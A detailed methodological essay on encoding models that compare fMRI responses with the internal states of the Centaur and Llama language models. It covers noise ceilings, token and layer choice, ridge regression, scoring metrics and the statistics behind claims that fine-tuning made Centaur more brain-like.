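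Tuckute and colleagues started from five broad areas where most people in earlier studies had shown this effect. Within these, they kept the 10% of voxels that responded most strongly in each participant. The network can therefore be in somewhat different places in two participants but have the same function. This seems to have helped, because their encoding model predicted the responses less well when they drew the borders by anatomy instead. The two-step analysis, by contrast, uses the borders in the Schaefer atlas, which come from patterns of correlated activity in other people's brains and are in the same place for everyone.

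They then averaged over the whole network and all five readers, which left one number per sentence. Averaging over the network is defensible here because its five areas responded similarly, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.83 across the 1,000 sentences. Averaging over readers is possible because they all read the same sentences. It removes a lot of noise, but also any differences between individual readers' brain responses.

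| | Two-step task | Sentence reading |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 5 |
| Events per person | about 450 | 1,000 |
| Where | about 121 regions, same borders for everyone | language network, found in each person |
| Averaged over people | no | yes |
| Numbers to predict | about 5.1 million | 1,000 |

Each number in the two-step data is much noisier than in the other dataset, even though the last row makes the two-step data look far richer. Comparing prediction scores directly between the two datasets would be a mistake.

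### Estimating the noise ceiling

To judge a score one needs the noise ceiling, and the simplest way to get it is to show people the same thing twice. Suppose each measured response is a true signal plus independent noise, and that two measurements of the same event correlate at ρ. Then ρ is the share of the variance that is signal, and a perfect model, which predicts the signal exactly, would correlate with a single measurement at √ρ. If the analyst averages k repeats, the share of signal rises to

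ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.32 for one measurement and 0.50 for the average of three. In one of the datasets in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, people read every sentence in three separate sessions. However, repeats use up scanner time and bore participants. Tuckute and colleagues showed each sentence only once to keep participants attentive.

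They estimated the ceiling from agreement between readers instead, and got 0.56 for the left-hemisphere language network, so about 31% of the variance in the group average was signal. Their encoding model, built on GPT2-XL, reached 0.38. Treating the five readers as five repeats in the formula above gives a ceiling of only about 0.29 for a single reader, which roughly indicates how much the averaging helped.

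*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* uses a related method. It fits a model of the responses that people share, uses that model to predict each person's brain activity, and correlates the prediction with the measured activity on sentences not used in the fitting.

Any ceiling of this kind counts differences between people as noise. Tuckute and colleagues found a ceiling of about zero in the right half of the default mode network, a set of regions that are active when people are left to their own thoughts. The measurements there may have been poor, or the readers may have responded reliably but each in their own way. We cannot tell which from agreement between people. A model fitted to one person could exceed such a ceiling if it captured something real and specific to that person.

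Neither method works for the two-step task. No two players see the same sequence of events, because the rewards depend partly on luck and partly on the player's choices. Events don't really repeat for the same player either. The player's expectations change between a treasure in round 12 and one in round 90, and the test is about the response to those expectations. Treating similar events as repeats, such as all treasures after a rare transition, would count the effect of changing expectations as noise and put the ceiling too low. Another option is to estimate the scanner noise from the residuals ε(t) and work out how much of the variation in the beta estimates it could produce. This is probably the better approach, although it would treat brain activity unrelated to the task, such as passing thoughts, as signal to be explained.

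Binz and colleagues report plain correlations for the two-step data. Centaur and Llama can still be compared within any one region, since the noise is the same for both. Comparisons between regions are harder to interpret because the noise may differ. In the sentence data, the ceilings ranged from 0.56 in the language network to about zero elsewhere, and the two-step data may well be as uneven. If Centaur's advantage over Llama were larger in visual cortex than in the ventral striatum, it could be because fine-tuning mostly sharpened the model's record of events on the screen, or just because the striatum is harder to measure.

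## Extracting the model's internal states for the same events

The processed scans give one number per brain region for each first choice, second choice and feedback. The encoding regression also needs a vector from the language model for each of these events. Llama and Centaur take only text, so the researcher writes out the scanning session as a transcript, runs the model over it, and saves the residual stream at the positions that correspond to the events. Several choices in this process look minor but can change which model predicts brain activity better.

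### From a scanning session to a transcript

Binz and colleagues publish the start of one scanned player's transcript. It follows the rules of the spaceship game but uses letters instead of carpets or spaceships. Option O usually leads to state C and option N to state S. State C offers options B and H, state S offers G and X, and any of these four may yield a gold coin. The transcript then describes the rounds in nearly identical sentences.

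In the fifth round, the player presses O, lands in S on a rare transition, presses X and gets a coin. The researcher reads three internal states from this round:

| Event | Text just before the reading point | Already in the input | Not yet in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | "You are presented with options N and O. You press" | instructions, all earlier rounds, the two options | the key O and everything after it |
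| Second choice | "You are presented with option G and option X. You press" | also the key O and the arrival in S | the key X and the coin |
| Feedback | "You receive 1 coins." | the whole round | the next round |

The player pressed O again in round six, as a habit-like learner would, but after winning a coin on another rare transition in round eight, the player switched, as a planner would. A model has to allow for both kinds of behaviour to predict this person well.

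The transcript leaves out much that affects the brain, including the pictures on the screen, the waiting times and how long the player took to decide. At roughly 45 tokens per round, a transcript of 150 rounds is about 7,000 tokens long, well within the length of the texts Centaur trained on.

### Before a choice and after feedback

A single run over the transcript is enough to extract the internal state for every event, because the model's attention never reaches later text. But reading a state even one token too early or too late can invalidate the comparison. If the researcher reads the state at the key itself instead of just before it, the input already contains the choice, and predicting motor activity becomes trivial. If they read the feedback state at the word "receive", the input does not yet include the coin. Printing the tokens around a few reading points can reveal these errors.

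Binz and colleagues extracted the model's internal states before each choice and after feedback, but their methods section doesn't name the exact token. Two natural candidates before a choice are the full stop after the list of options, where the next word is always "You", and the pair of opening angle brackets, where the next token is the key. Centaur's training loss applied to its predictions at the brackets, so fine-tuning should have improved its prediction of the choice most there. Using the states at the brackets therefore probably favours Centaur, especially in brain areas that control the hand. A gain that also appears at the full stop would be harder to attribute to this advantage.

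The loss never applied to the words about coins, so fine-tuning could improve the internal states at feedback only indirectly, because later positions use them through attention to predict later choices. No later position uses the output of the last layer, so if Centaur's final-layer state at feedback matches brain activity better than Llama's, the improvement is a by-product of training the same adapters for other positions.

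The sentence-reading data are simpler. The input is a single sentence, such as "We were sitting on the couch.", with no instructions or history.

### Which layer to read

With 80 layers and about 450 events, one player's session gives about 36,000 vectors of 8,192 numbers each, or about 295 million numbers. At two bytes per number, the data for all 94 players takes up about 55 gigabytes per model. This is manageable, so it makes sense to save every layer.

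Middle layers often predict brain data best. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies published from 2023 onwards and found this to be a general but not uniform trend. The usual explanation is that the first layers stay close to the individual words, the middle layers combine words into more general meanings, and the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. One of the reviewed studies found that layers whose states vary along more independent directions also match the brain better, and that these layers tend to be in the middle. The review also describes supporting work from outside neuroscience, in which middle layers outperformed final ones on 32 language benchmarks, by up to 16%.

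The depth of the best layer varies between models, however, and is not always near the middle. In the sentence-reading test, Binz and colleagues found the best predictions at around layer 20, a quarter of the way through the model. This fits an earlier result in the review, where LLaMA models peaked fairly early and then declined slowly, while OPT models, another family from Meta, peaked about three quarters of the way through. In Whisper, a speech model, the scores kept rising with depth.

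The best layer can also depend on the brain region and the timing of the brain response. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found that the match peaked at intermediate layers in all three models it tested, but in the primary auditory cortex the match during comprehension rose again near the output. *Scaling and Context Steer LLMs Along the Same Computational Path* compared 17 language models with recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook, and found that the first layers best matched the earliest brain responses. fMRI is too slow to separate early responses from later ones, so the single best layer for an fMRI region may be a compromise between layers that match different stages.

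Almost all of this evidence comes from people reading, listening or watching, and may not carry over to decisions. Llama and Centaur compute the odds of the two keys directly from the final state, so a regression could most easily extract information about the coming choice from layers near the end of the model. In their preprint, Binz and colleagues show results for individual regions at layer 20 and report a similar pattern at all layers. Results from every layer are more informative than results from any one, particularly if Centaur's advantage in motor areas grows towards the model's output.

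### One token or an average

Some researchers average the internal states over all tokens instead of using a single token's. Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, using scans of 170 people thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. They checked whether objects that produced similar brain activity also produced similar internal states, rather than fitting a regression. The best layer was most often 15% to 25% of the way through the model when they used the last token, and in the final 15% when they used the average.

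The choice also affected the main findings. Larger models matched one brain network better when the last token was used (a correlation of 0.55), and models that were better at the creative task matched it better when the average was used (0.52). Each relationship was weaker under the other method, so reporting only one method would have changed the conclusion about what makes a model brain-like.

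Averaging over the whole transcript would work poorly for the two-step task. After 7,000 tokens, another round of 45 tokens makes up less than 1% of the average, so winning a coin in that round would barely change the vector. The vector would mostly drift with position in the text, which can produce misleading correlations. Averaging over the current round is more reasonable if the average stops before the key press.

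### How much earlier text to include

The published transcript keeps every earlier round, as Psych-101 does. This seems right for a learning task, because the current screen doesn't show what the options are worth. But keeping the earlier rounds doesn't guarantee that they help predict brain activity.

Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, studied people who learned unfamiliar video games in the scanner. They gave language models a text description of what each player saw and recorded the model's internal state at the last input token, before it produced any output. Cutting the history to 10% of its length or adding hints about the games to the instructions made little difference to how well these states predicted brain activity. They conclude that the predictions relied on how the models represented the current state of the game, not on learning or planning.

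A similar cut would be a useful test for Centaur. With only the current round in the input, no model can estimate an option's value from past rewards, so better value estimates could not explain any advantage Centaur still had over Llama. Keeping the last ten or twenty rounds would also be informative, because it should remove little information about a fast learner but more about a slow one. For a habit-like learner with a learning rate of 0.4, the last ten choices of an option determine 99.4% of its estimated value (1 − 0.6¹⁰). At a learning rate of 0.1, they determine about 65%.

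### The same text and the same compression

Llama and Centaur should receive exactly the same text, including the angle brackets and the order of the options. Part of Centaur's gain over Llama could still come from familiarity with the format, because Centaur, unlike Llama, was trained on millions of lines in which these brackets mark a human choice. One check is to rewrite the transcripts in ordinary prose for both models and see how much of the gain remains, although the new text would also differ from the kind Centaur was trained on.

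Numerical precision also affects the comparison. Rounding Llama's weights to four bits changes its internal states somewhat, and Centaur's adapters may have learned to correct for some of this. If the researcher compares Centaur with a 16-bit Llama, the difference in scores reflects both fine-tuning and rounding. Binz and colleagues don't specify the precision of the Llama in their brain analysis. The simplest solution is to load one four-bit model and run each transcript twice, first with the adapters attached and then with them detached.

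Different kinds of model are much harder to compare fairly. Botos and colleagues also tested an agent that infers the rules of a game and plans with them. They represented it with reused vectors that describe its theory of the rules but leave out its planning, exploration and actions, and they acknowledge that this is far from a complete representation. The language models outperformed the agent by roughly a factor of ten, but some of that gap may come from what the vectors left out. The language models were also at a disadvantage, because extracting their internal states before any output excludes the reasoning they would normally write down.

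### Reducing 8,192 numbers

Each player has about 450 events, far fewer than the 8,192 numbers in each vector. Binz and colleagues therefore reduced the vectors by principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the internal states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction and there are m directions in total, they kept the smallest number k for which

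(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₘ) ≥ 0.95

Each event's vector then becomes k numbers, which are its positions along those directions. With 300 events from two scanning blocks, k can be at most 299. Binz and colleagues don't give the values of k.

The dimensionality reduction keeps whatever varies most in a model's states, which may not be what the brain tracks. Suppose the difference in value between two options accounts for 0.01% of the variance in Llama's states and 2% in Centaur's. The reduction could discard it for Llama and keep it for Centaur, and Centaur would then score higher even though both models had computed the same quantity. This would be a real effect of fine-tuning, but it would show only that the information had become more prominent. Ridge regression can use all 8,192 numbers directly, so an analyst can check whether the gain remains without the reduction.

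Keeping a fixed share of the variance also gives different models different numbers of components. If each component has 97% of the variance of the one before it in one model, and 98% in another, the first model needs about 100 components to reach 95% of the total variance and the second needs about 150. The regression for the second model then has about 50% more predictors, which could raise its score by capturing more information or lower it by adding noise.

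Larger language models often predict brain activity better, but they also have longer vectors, which give the encoding model more predictors. López-Cardona and colleagues discuss a study in which this advantage shrank or even reversed after controlling for vector length. Centaur and Llama have vectors of the same length, so their number of predictors can differ only because of the reduction. The problem would be more serious in a comparison of Centaur with Minitaur, whose vectors are half as long.

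Botos and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the same number of components for nearly every model. They also computed the components from the training data alone and applied them unchanged to the test data. This second precaution has no downside, but it matters less because the reduction never uses the brain scans.

### Choosing the layer without the test data

Many papers score every layer on the test data and report the highest score. This biases the result upwards, because random error helps determine which layer scores highest. If 80 layers had the same true score and independent errors, the highest score would average about 2.4 standard errors too high. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the real bias is smaller. It affects both Centaur and Llama, but not necessarily by the same amount. The bias tends to be larger when scores form a broad plateau across layers than when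 they have one sharp peak, because more layers could score highest by chance.

Ismayilzada and colleagues also used the best layer, then checked the result by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. The relationship with model size still held. Botos and colleagues plotted the median and worst layers next to the best, so readers can see how much the results depend on which layer is chosen.

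A fair comparison of Centaur and Llama varies only the adapters, so both runs use the same transcripts, four-bit weights and reading points. At each layer, the analyst fits the components on the training blocks and keeps the same number for both models, such as 100. The analyst then reports results for all 80 layers or picks one layer using only the training blocks. No rule determines which token to read, how much history to include or how many components to keep, so the analyst should fix these choices before looking at the scores or report how the result changes when they vary.

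## Fitting the regression and scoring its predictions

Each event in a player's session now has one number per brain region and one vector per language model. The regression fits weights that predict the number from the vector. This is hard because a session contains only a few hundred noisy events, while each vector has thousands of entries.

### Ridge regression

The vectors for n events form the rows of a matrix X, which has a column for each of the p features, and the region's responses form a column y. Subtracting the mean from y and from every column of X removes the need for a constant term. Ordinary least squares finds the weights w that minimise the sum of squared errors, ‖y − Xw‖². If p is larger than n, infinitely many choices of w usually reproduce the training responses exactly, including the noise, and most of them predict new events badly.

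Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

For any λ above zero, this has exactly one solution, however many features there are. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue of XᵀX before the inversion. Each eigenvalue measures how much the features vary along one direction. Without the penalty, directions with tiny eigenvalues get unstable weights. If λ is too small, the regression still fits noise, and if λ is too large, the regression underuses good features.

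Take two uncorrelated features with XᵀX = diag(10, 1) and Xᵀy = (10, 1). The matrix is diagonal, so each weight is just its entry in Xᵀy divided by its eigenvalue plus λ:

| λ | Weight on the large feature | Weight on the small feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/10 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| 1 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 10 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

Without a penalty, both features get a weight of 1. At λ = 10, the large feature keeps half its weight and the small one keeps an eleventh. A small feature needs a large weight to change the prediction much, and the penalty discourages large weights.

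### Two blocks for fitting, one for testing

Binz and colleagues fitted a separate regression for every participant and region. They fitted the weights on two of the three scanning blocks and tested them on the remaining one. About 150 rounds with three events each gave them roughly 300 events for fitting and 150 for testing.

The raw vectors have about 27 times as many features as there are training events. Reducing them to principal components leaves at most 299 components, still almost one per event. With 299 components and no penalty, the regression could match all 300 training responses perfectly and capture very little about the brain. The penalty therefore matters a great deal, and the analyst has to choose λ without looking at the test block.

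Binz and colleagues did this by nested cross-validation. They don't give the values of λ they tried or say how they divided the training data, but a sensible version for three blocks goes like this:

1. Set block 3 aside.
2. For each candidate λ, fit the weights on block 1 and score them on block 2, then fit on block 2 and score on block 1.
3. Pick the λ with the best average score.
4. Refit on blocks 1 and 2 together with that λ, and predict block 3 once.

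The analyst can then repeat all four steps with blocks 1 and 2 as the test block and average the three scores.

Other experiments suit other ways of dividing the training data. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, each regression had only 83 training sounds, and the researchers chose λ by leaving out one sound at a time and predicting it from the other 82. In the two-step task, leaving out single events would tend to make λ too small, because events a few seconds apart have overlapping blood responses and the left-out event would not really be new. Leaving out whole blocks largely avoids this. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* goes further and leaves out whole scanning sessions. Shuffling events between the training and test data would be worse than leaving out single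 events, because it can inflate the final score as well as distort λ.

The range of λ should be wide. If every number in Centaur's states were ten times as large as in Llama's, Centaur would need a λ a hundred times as large for the same effect, so using the same λ for both would penalise them differently. The metamer study tried 81 values from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁴⁰, which is surely enough. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* avoids the problem by using fractional ridge regression, which searches over a fraction between 0 (maximum shrinkage) and 1 (none), whatever the scale of the features. With either method, the analyst should choose the penalty separately for each model, participant and region, and check that the chosen values don't cluster at either end of the range.

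One layer of one model requires 94 × 121 = 11,374 regressions. The matrix inversion takes the most computation, but it depends only on X and λ, so the analyst can reuse it for all 121 of a participant's regions. To use all 8,192 numbers instead of principal components, the analyst can rewrite the solution as w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, which requires inverting only a 300 by 300 matrix. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) provides free Python notebooks for most of these steps.

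### Raising the score without adding information

The small example above has an awkward consequence for Centaur. The consequence is derived below from the ridge formula and is not a published finding about the model.

Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the small feature by √10 and changes nothing else. Now XᵀX = diag(10, 10) and Xᵀy = (10, 3.16). At λ = 10, the weight on the scaled feature is 3.16/20 = 0.16. Because the feature is also 3.16 times as large, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.5 on the original feature, compared with 0.09 before fine-tuning. The regression now uses the feature more than five times as heavily, although the feature contains the same information.

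How much this raises the score depends on how many irrelevant features the model has. Suppose a model's states vary along 100 uncorrelated directions of equal size, and a brain region follows only one of them, which accounts for 5% of the variance in the region's measurements. A perfect regression would then score √0.05 = 0.22. With 300 training events, the regression also gives small accidental weights to the other 99 directions, which lowers the expected score to about 0.08. Changing λ doesn't help, because it scales all 100 weights equally and a correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the predictions.

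If fine-tuning increases the variance along the useful direction tenfold, a regression with a heavy penalty shrinks the useless directions about ten times as much as the useful one, and the score rises to about 0.21. Without the penalty, the score would stay at 0.08. The fine-tuned model's score therefore goes from poor to nearly perfect, even though its states could be produced by stretching the base model's states along one direction.

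Dupré la Tour and colleagues prove that giving a group of features its own penalty is mathematically the same as rescaling the group and using one penalty for all features. In the example, the tenfold increase in variance is therefore equivalent to leaving Llama unchanged and cutting the penalty on one direction to a tenth.

It seems quite plausible that Centaur's training strengthened a few useful directions, since even a low-rank adapter can do that. This would be interesting, because the training would have selected features that the brain also responds to, but it would be weaker evidence than if the model had learned to compute something new.

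An analyst could test whether Llama already contains the relevant information in a linearly usable form by learning a linear map from its states to Centaur's at the same layer. The map needs no brain data, so the analyst can fit it to the transcripts of the other 93 players, which contain about 42,000 events. The analyst then applies it to the remaining player's Llama states and runs the usual regression on the result. If these converted states score as well as Centaur's own, Llama already contained the information in a form that a linear regression could in principle use. If they score clearly lower, Centaur probably contains information that no linear transformation of Llama's states can supply. Scaling all the principal components to equal variance is a quicker check, though a rougher one, because it also inflates components that are mostly noise.

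There is a more general theory of how the size of a model's directions affects its score. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, write the expected error of a ridge regression as a sum over directions:

E = Σᵢ WᵢEᵢ, where Eᵢ ∝ 1/(n·sᵢ + κ)²

Here Wᵢ is the share of the neural variance that lies along direction i, sᵢ is the size of that direction in the model, n is the number of training examples, and κ depends on the penalty and all the sizes. A model predicts well if much of the neural variance lies along its large directions. When Canatar and colleagues used 516 layers from 32 vision networks to predict recordings from visual cortex, the formula closely matched the actual errors.

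They also combined the sizes from one network with the shares Wᵢ from another, to see which explained a better score. Trained networks beat untrained ones mainly because of better alignment, meaning a better match between the neural variance and the network's large directions. Better alignment does not necessarily mean that training added information, because stretching one useful direction until it becomes the largest also puts more of the neural variance along a large direction. Running the same analysis on Llama and Centaur would be worthwhile, but it could not replace the linear map.

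### What the correlation ignores

The prediction score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted responses ŷ and the measured responses y in the test block:

r = Σ(ŷₜ − mean ŷ)(yₜ − mean y) / √[Σ(ŷₜ − mean ŷ)² · Σ(yₜ − mean y)²]

Subtracting the means removes any constant offset, and the denominator removes the scale. If a region's responses to three events are 1, 2 and 3, then predictions of 11, 12 and 13 score a perfect 1. The main alternative, variance explained, does not forgive this:

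R² = 1 − Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² / Σ(yₜ − mean y)²

For the same predictions, R² is 1 − 300/2 = −149. A negative R² means that the predictions do worse than always guessing the mean.

Correlation ignores errors in the scale and average level of the predictions. This is mostly an advantage for fMRI, because the signal's units are arbitrary, its average level can differ between blocks, and ridge regression deliberately shrinks its predictions. R² is better when the size of the predictions matters, or when the analyst wants to measure how much each of several groups of features contributes to a prediction. R² is also easier to interpret. Centaur's average correlation peaks at about 0.37, and a single correlation of that size means that the predictions explain 14% of the variance, even after the best possible rescaling.

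The correlation does depend on average differences between kinds of event. Binz and colleagues describe one regression per participant and region, so they apparently pooled first choices, second choices and feedback. Suppose a region reacts more strongly to feedback than to choices, and the kind of event accounts for 14% of the variance in its activity. A model given only the kind of event, with no information about values, rewards or the player, would then reach a correlation of 0.37 in that region. Llama and Centaur can both get the kind of event from the transcript, so it can't easily explain the difference between their scores, but it could explain much of the predictive accuracy they share. Scoring each kind of event separately would remove this effect.

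Single scores are also imprecise. With 150 test events, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, and more if neighbouring events are not independent. The score for one region in one person is therefore close to useless for comparing two similar models, so the comparison has to rely on averages over many people. The usual way to estimate what chance alone would produce is to shuffle the test responses many times and recompute the correlation each time. The study of object dimensions used 10,000 shuffles for each fold.

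### Dividing by the noise ceiling

If r is the score and c the noise ceiling, the normalised score is r/c. In the sentence-reading study by Tuckute and colleagues, the encoding model scored 0.38 against a ceiling of 0.56, which is 68% of the ceiling. Measured by variance, it reached 0.38²/0.56² = 46%. Both figures are correct, so a paper that reports a percentage of the ceiling needs to specify whether the scores were squared.

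Normalising can change which of two models does better on average across regions, even though it can't change which does better in any one region, where it divides both scores by the same number. Suppose Centaur leads Llama by 0.02 in a region with a ceiling of 0.5, and trails by 0.01 in a region with a ceiling of 0.1. Centaur's raw score is higher by 0.005 on average. After normalising, Centaur leads by 0.04 in the first region and trails by 0.10 in the second, so Llama leads by 0.03 on average. The noisier region now dominates the average, and its ceiling is probably the less certain of the two. An analyst who normalises should exclude regions with very low ceilings, using a cutoff fixed in advance.

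The choice of ceiling also matters. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos. They calculated how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, and how well the average of nine people predicts the tenth. The second ceiling is substantially higher because averaging removes noise. The best models matched or beat the first in almost every region, but a model that does so may still leave most of the measured variance unexplained. Höfling and colleagues also doubt that the finer differences that appear after dividing scores by this lower ceiling mean much.

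### Correlations across regions

The general-purpose models in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* scored between 0.86 and 0.93 when they wrote out values for 14 brain regions. These scores are not directly comparable with Centaur's 0.37, which measures something different.

The paper calculates its correlation across the 14 regions at one moment, and then averages over moments. Centaur's score is a correlation over time within one region. The two can disagree completely, as these invented numbers show. Each cell gives the measured response, then the predicted one:

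| Region | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Correlation over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 3.2, 2.8 | 2.8, 3.2 | 3.0, 3.0 | −1 |
| Motor cortex | 1.8, 2.2 | 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0, 2.0 | −1 |
| Striatum | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0 | −1 |
| Correlation across regions | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | |

The predictions are as wrong as possible about how each region's response changes from event to event. Their score across regions still averages 0.95 because they rank the regions correctly, with visual cortex responding most and the striatum least.

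The language models could easily have learned this order from their instructions, which included two example profiles, one for each step of the game. These two profiles correlate at about 0.89. Even a cruder prediction than a copied profile would score well. Nine of the 14 regions are visual and the other five lie deep in the brain. In the example for the second step, a prediction with one value for all the visual regions and a lower one for all the deep regions would correlate with the full profile at 0.86.

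The models also had little chance to predict anything beyond the average profile. They apparently played their own games, with simulated rewards, and the analysis matched their choices to the human ones by position in the session. It would then compare a model's choice in round 40 with a person's brain activity in round 40 of a different game.

The paper acknowledges most of these limitations. Besides the role of the stable profile, it notes that the experiment is not a strict replication, because the internal states from the original analysis were not available. It also notes that its correlations are not directly comparable with Centaur's and that the predicted responses differed greatly in size from the measured ones. It concludes that a correlation across regions is a weak and permissive sign of neural plausibility.

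That conclusion is right, and it is a useful warning about any study that reports such correlations. But the result doesn't weaken the evidence for Centaur's alignment with the brain, as the paper's discussion suggests it does, because copying a fixed profile can't produce a correlation over time. A more relevant test would have the models write out values for the games that people actually played in the scanner, then correlate those values over time within each region. If general-purpose models scored close to 0.37 on that test, it would be a serious problem for the claim that Centaur is special.

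### Other measures of similarity

Some measures compare a model with the brain without fitting any weights. In representational similarity analysis, the researcher takes every pair of events (11,175 pairs for 150 events) and calculates how different the two brain patterns are, usually as 1 minus their correlation across voxels. The researcher does the same for the model's internal states and then correlates the two lists of differences. A high score means events with similar brain patterns also have similar internal states.

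Representational similarity analysis is stricter than regression because it has no weights to fit, so it can't raise a model's score by picking out a few useful directions. In the video study by Höfling and colleagues, the best models reached the brain-to-brain reference with regression but showed no similar sign of saturation with representational similarity. The drawback is that a direction with large variance but no relation to brain activity can hide a smaller one that tracks it. In the two-step task, events close together in time will look similar in the brain, because the blood responses overlap, and in the model, because the transcripts are nearly the same. Comparing only pairs from different blocks would be safer.

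Centred kernel alignment works on the same principle but uses a different formula. With the columns of X and of the brain data Y centred, its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if someone rotates the model's states or multiplies them all by the same number. Stretching a single direction does change it, however. Go back to the two features with XᵀX = diag(10, 1), and suppose that a region follows the small one exactly. CKA is then 1/√101 = 0.10. Multiply the small feature by √10 and CKA rises to 10/√200 = 0.71, though a regression without a penalty would predict the region perfectly in both cases. So if the worry is that fine-tuning merely enlarged what Llama already represented, CKA is a poor choice. It suits a different question, which is whether the things that vary most in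 the model are also those that vary most in the brain. With many features and few events it also tends to come out too high, and analysts should use a version that corrects for this.

Two proposals from 2026 try to get more out of the data than one score per region. One, by Höfling and colleagues, uses one person's activity in a region to predict another person's activity in every region. The resulting profile of scores is very consistent between people, and a good model of the region should produce the same profile. For example, a good model of the primary visual cortex shouldn't predict higher visual areas equally well, since those respond to more complex features. None of the models matched the human profiles as well as people matched each other, and some of the models with the highest ordinary scores did badly.

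A brain region with hundreds of voxels can respond along many dimensions, and two models can have the same average score while predicting different ones. To compare models on these dimensions, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, split repeated scans of the same images into halves and identified the response patterns that one half could reliably predict in the other. They then measured how much of each pattern lay within the range of a model's predictions, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

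They tested this on eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. In 29 of their comparisons, a trained vision network and an untrained one of the same design had almost equal prediction scores, differing by 0.002 on average. The trained networks scored 0.15 higher on average on the new measure. In 21 of the 29 pairs, this gap was larger than nearly all the differences between human brains with similarly matched scores. Nakamura and colleagues caution that a high value applies only to the region, data and type of regression tested, and doesn't make the model as a whole brain-like. They have tried the method only on early and intermediate visual areas.

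| Measure | What it needs | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | test events kept out of the fitting | comparing two models in the same region |
| Variance explained | the same, with predictions on the right scale | dividing credit among groups of features |
| Representational similarity | a voxel pattern for each event | when there is too little data to fit weights |
| Centred kernel alignment | a voxel pattern for each event | comparing what varies most in model and brain |
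| Patterns between regions | several people who saw the same events | separating models with similar scores |
| Recovery of response dimensions | repeats of the same event, with voxel patterns | finding what a model misses within a region |

The two newest methods would be hard to use on the two-step data, which have neither events shared between players nor true repeats. Averaging each region into one number also leaves only one dimension to recover. The sentence-reading data would suit the comparison between regions better. For the decision task, the correlation over time within each region is still the most practical score, as long as the analyst reports it by region and by kind of event and checks whether a linear map from Llama predicts the activity just as well.

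## Testing whether fine-tuning raised the score: the Centaur results

Binz and colleagues ran these regressions on the internal states of Centaur and Llama, for both the two-step task and the sentence-reading data. Centaur scored higher in both. They report a highly significant gain for the two-step task and a tiny, barely significant one for sentence reading. However, their statistics appear to treat closely related measurements as independent, which makes both results look more certain than they are. The two-step gain may well remain significant under a better test, but the sentence-reading gain probably would not.

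### The two-step result

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal states predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer they tested (P ≤ 0.001, one-sided t-tests on 11,374 measurements). They plot the scores on a vertical axis from 0.20 to 0.40 but don't state the average difference between the models in the text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* puts Centaur's highest score at about 0.37.

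The P-values are a poor guide to the size of the gap. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across the 11,374 measurements, an average gap of 0.003 would be enough for P = 0.001. Even a gap of 0.01 would be small in practice, because raising a correlation from 0.36 to 0.37 raises the explained variance from 13.0% to 13.7%.

Binz and colleagues used one-sided tests because they expected Centaur to do better. Two-sided tests would make little difference, since they would double the P-values to at most 0.002.

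The plot's layer axis is labelled from 10 to 40, but Llama has 80 layers, so the tests apparently cover only about the first half of the model. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that the two models' scores converge in the deeper layers. It argues that if fine-tuning makes only a marginal difference in the layers most likely to hold abstract information, it is hard to claim that fine-tuning brought the model closer to the brain.

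The narrowing is worth explaining, but the argument draws too strong a conclusion from it. The deepest layers in the plot are near the middle of the model, and the gap could widen again after them. Fine-tuning may also have let Centaur compute early what Llama computes only several layers later. Llama would then catch up by the middle layers, as the plot seems to show. One could test this by choosing each model's best layer on the training blocks and comparing those two layers on the test block. If the gap disappeared, fine-tuning would mostly have moved useful information to earlier layers.

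The same paper notes that Meta has not disclosed exactly what Llama was trained on, so the training data may include text about neuroscience and brain imaging. This could help explain why both models predict brain activity, but it can't easily explain the gap between them, because Centaur contains the same frozen weights as Llama.

### Regions are not independent measurements

Each of the 11,374 measurements is one person's score in one of the 121 regions. Binz and colleagues don't say how the tests handled the many scores from each person. The sample size suggests that they treated every score as independent, but confirming this would require checking their published analysis code.

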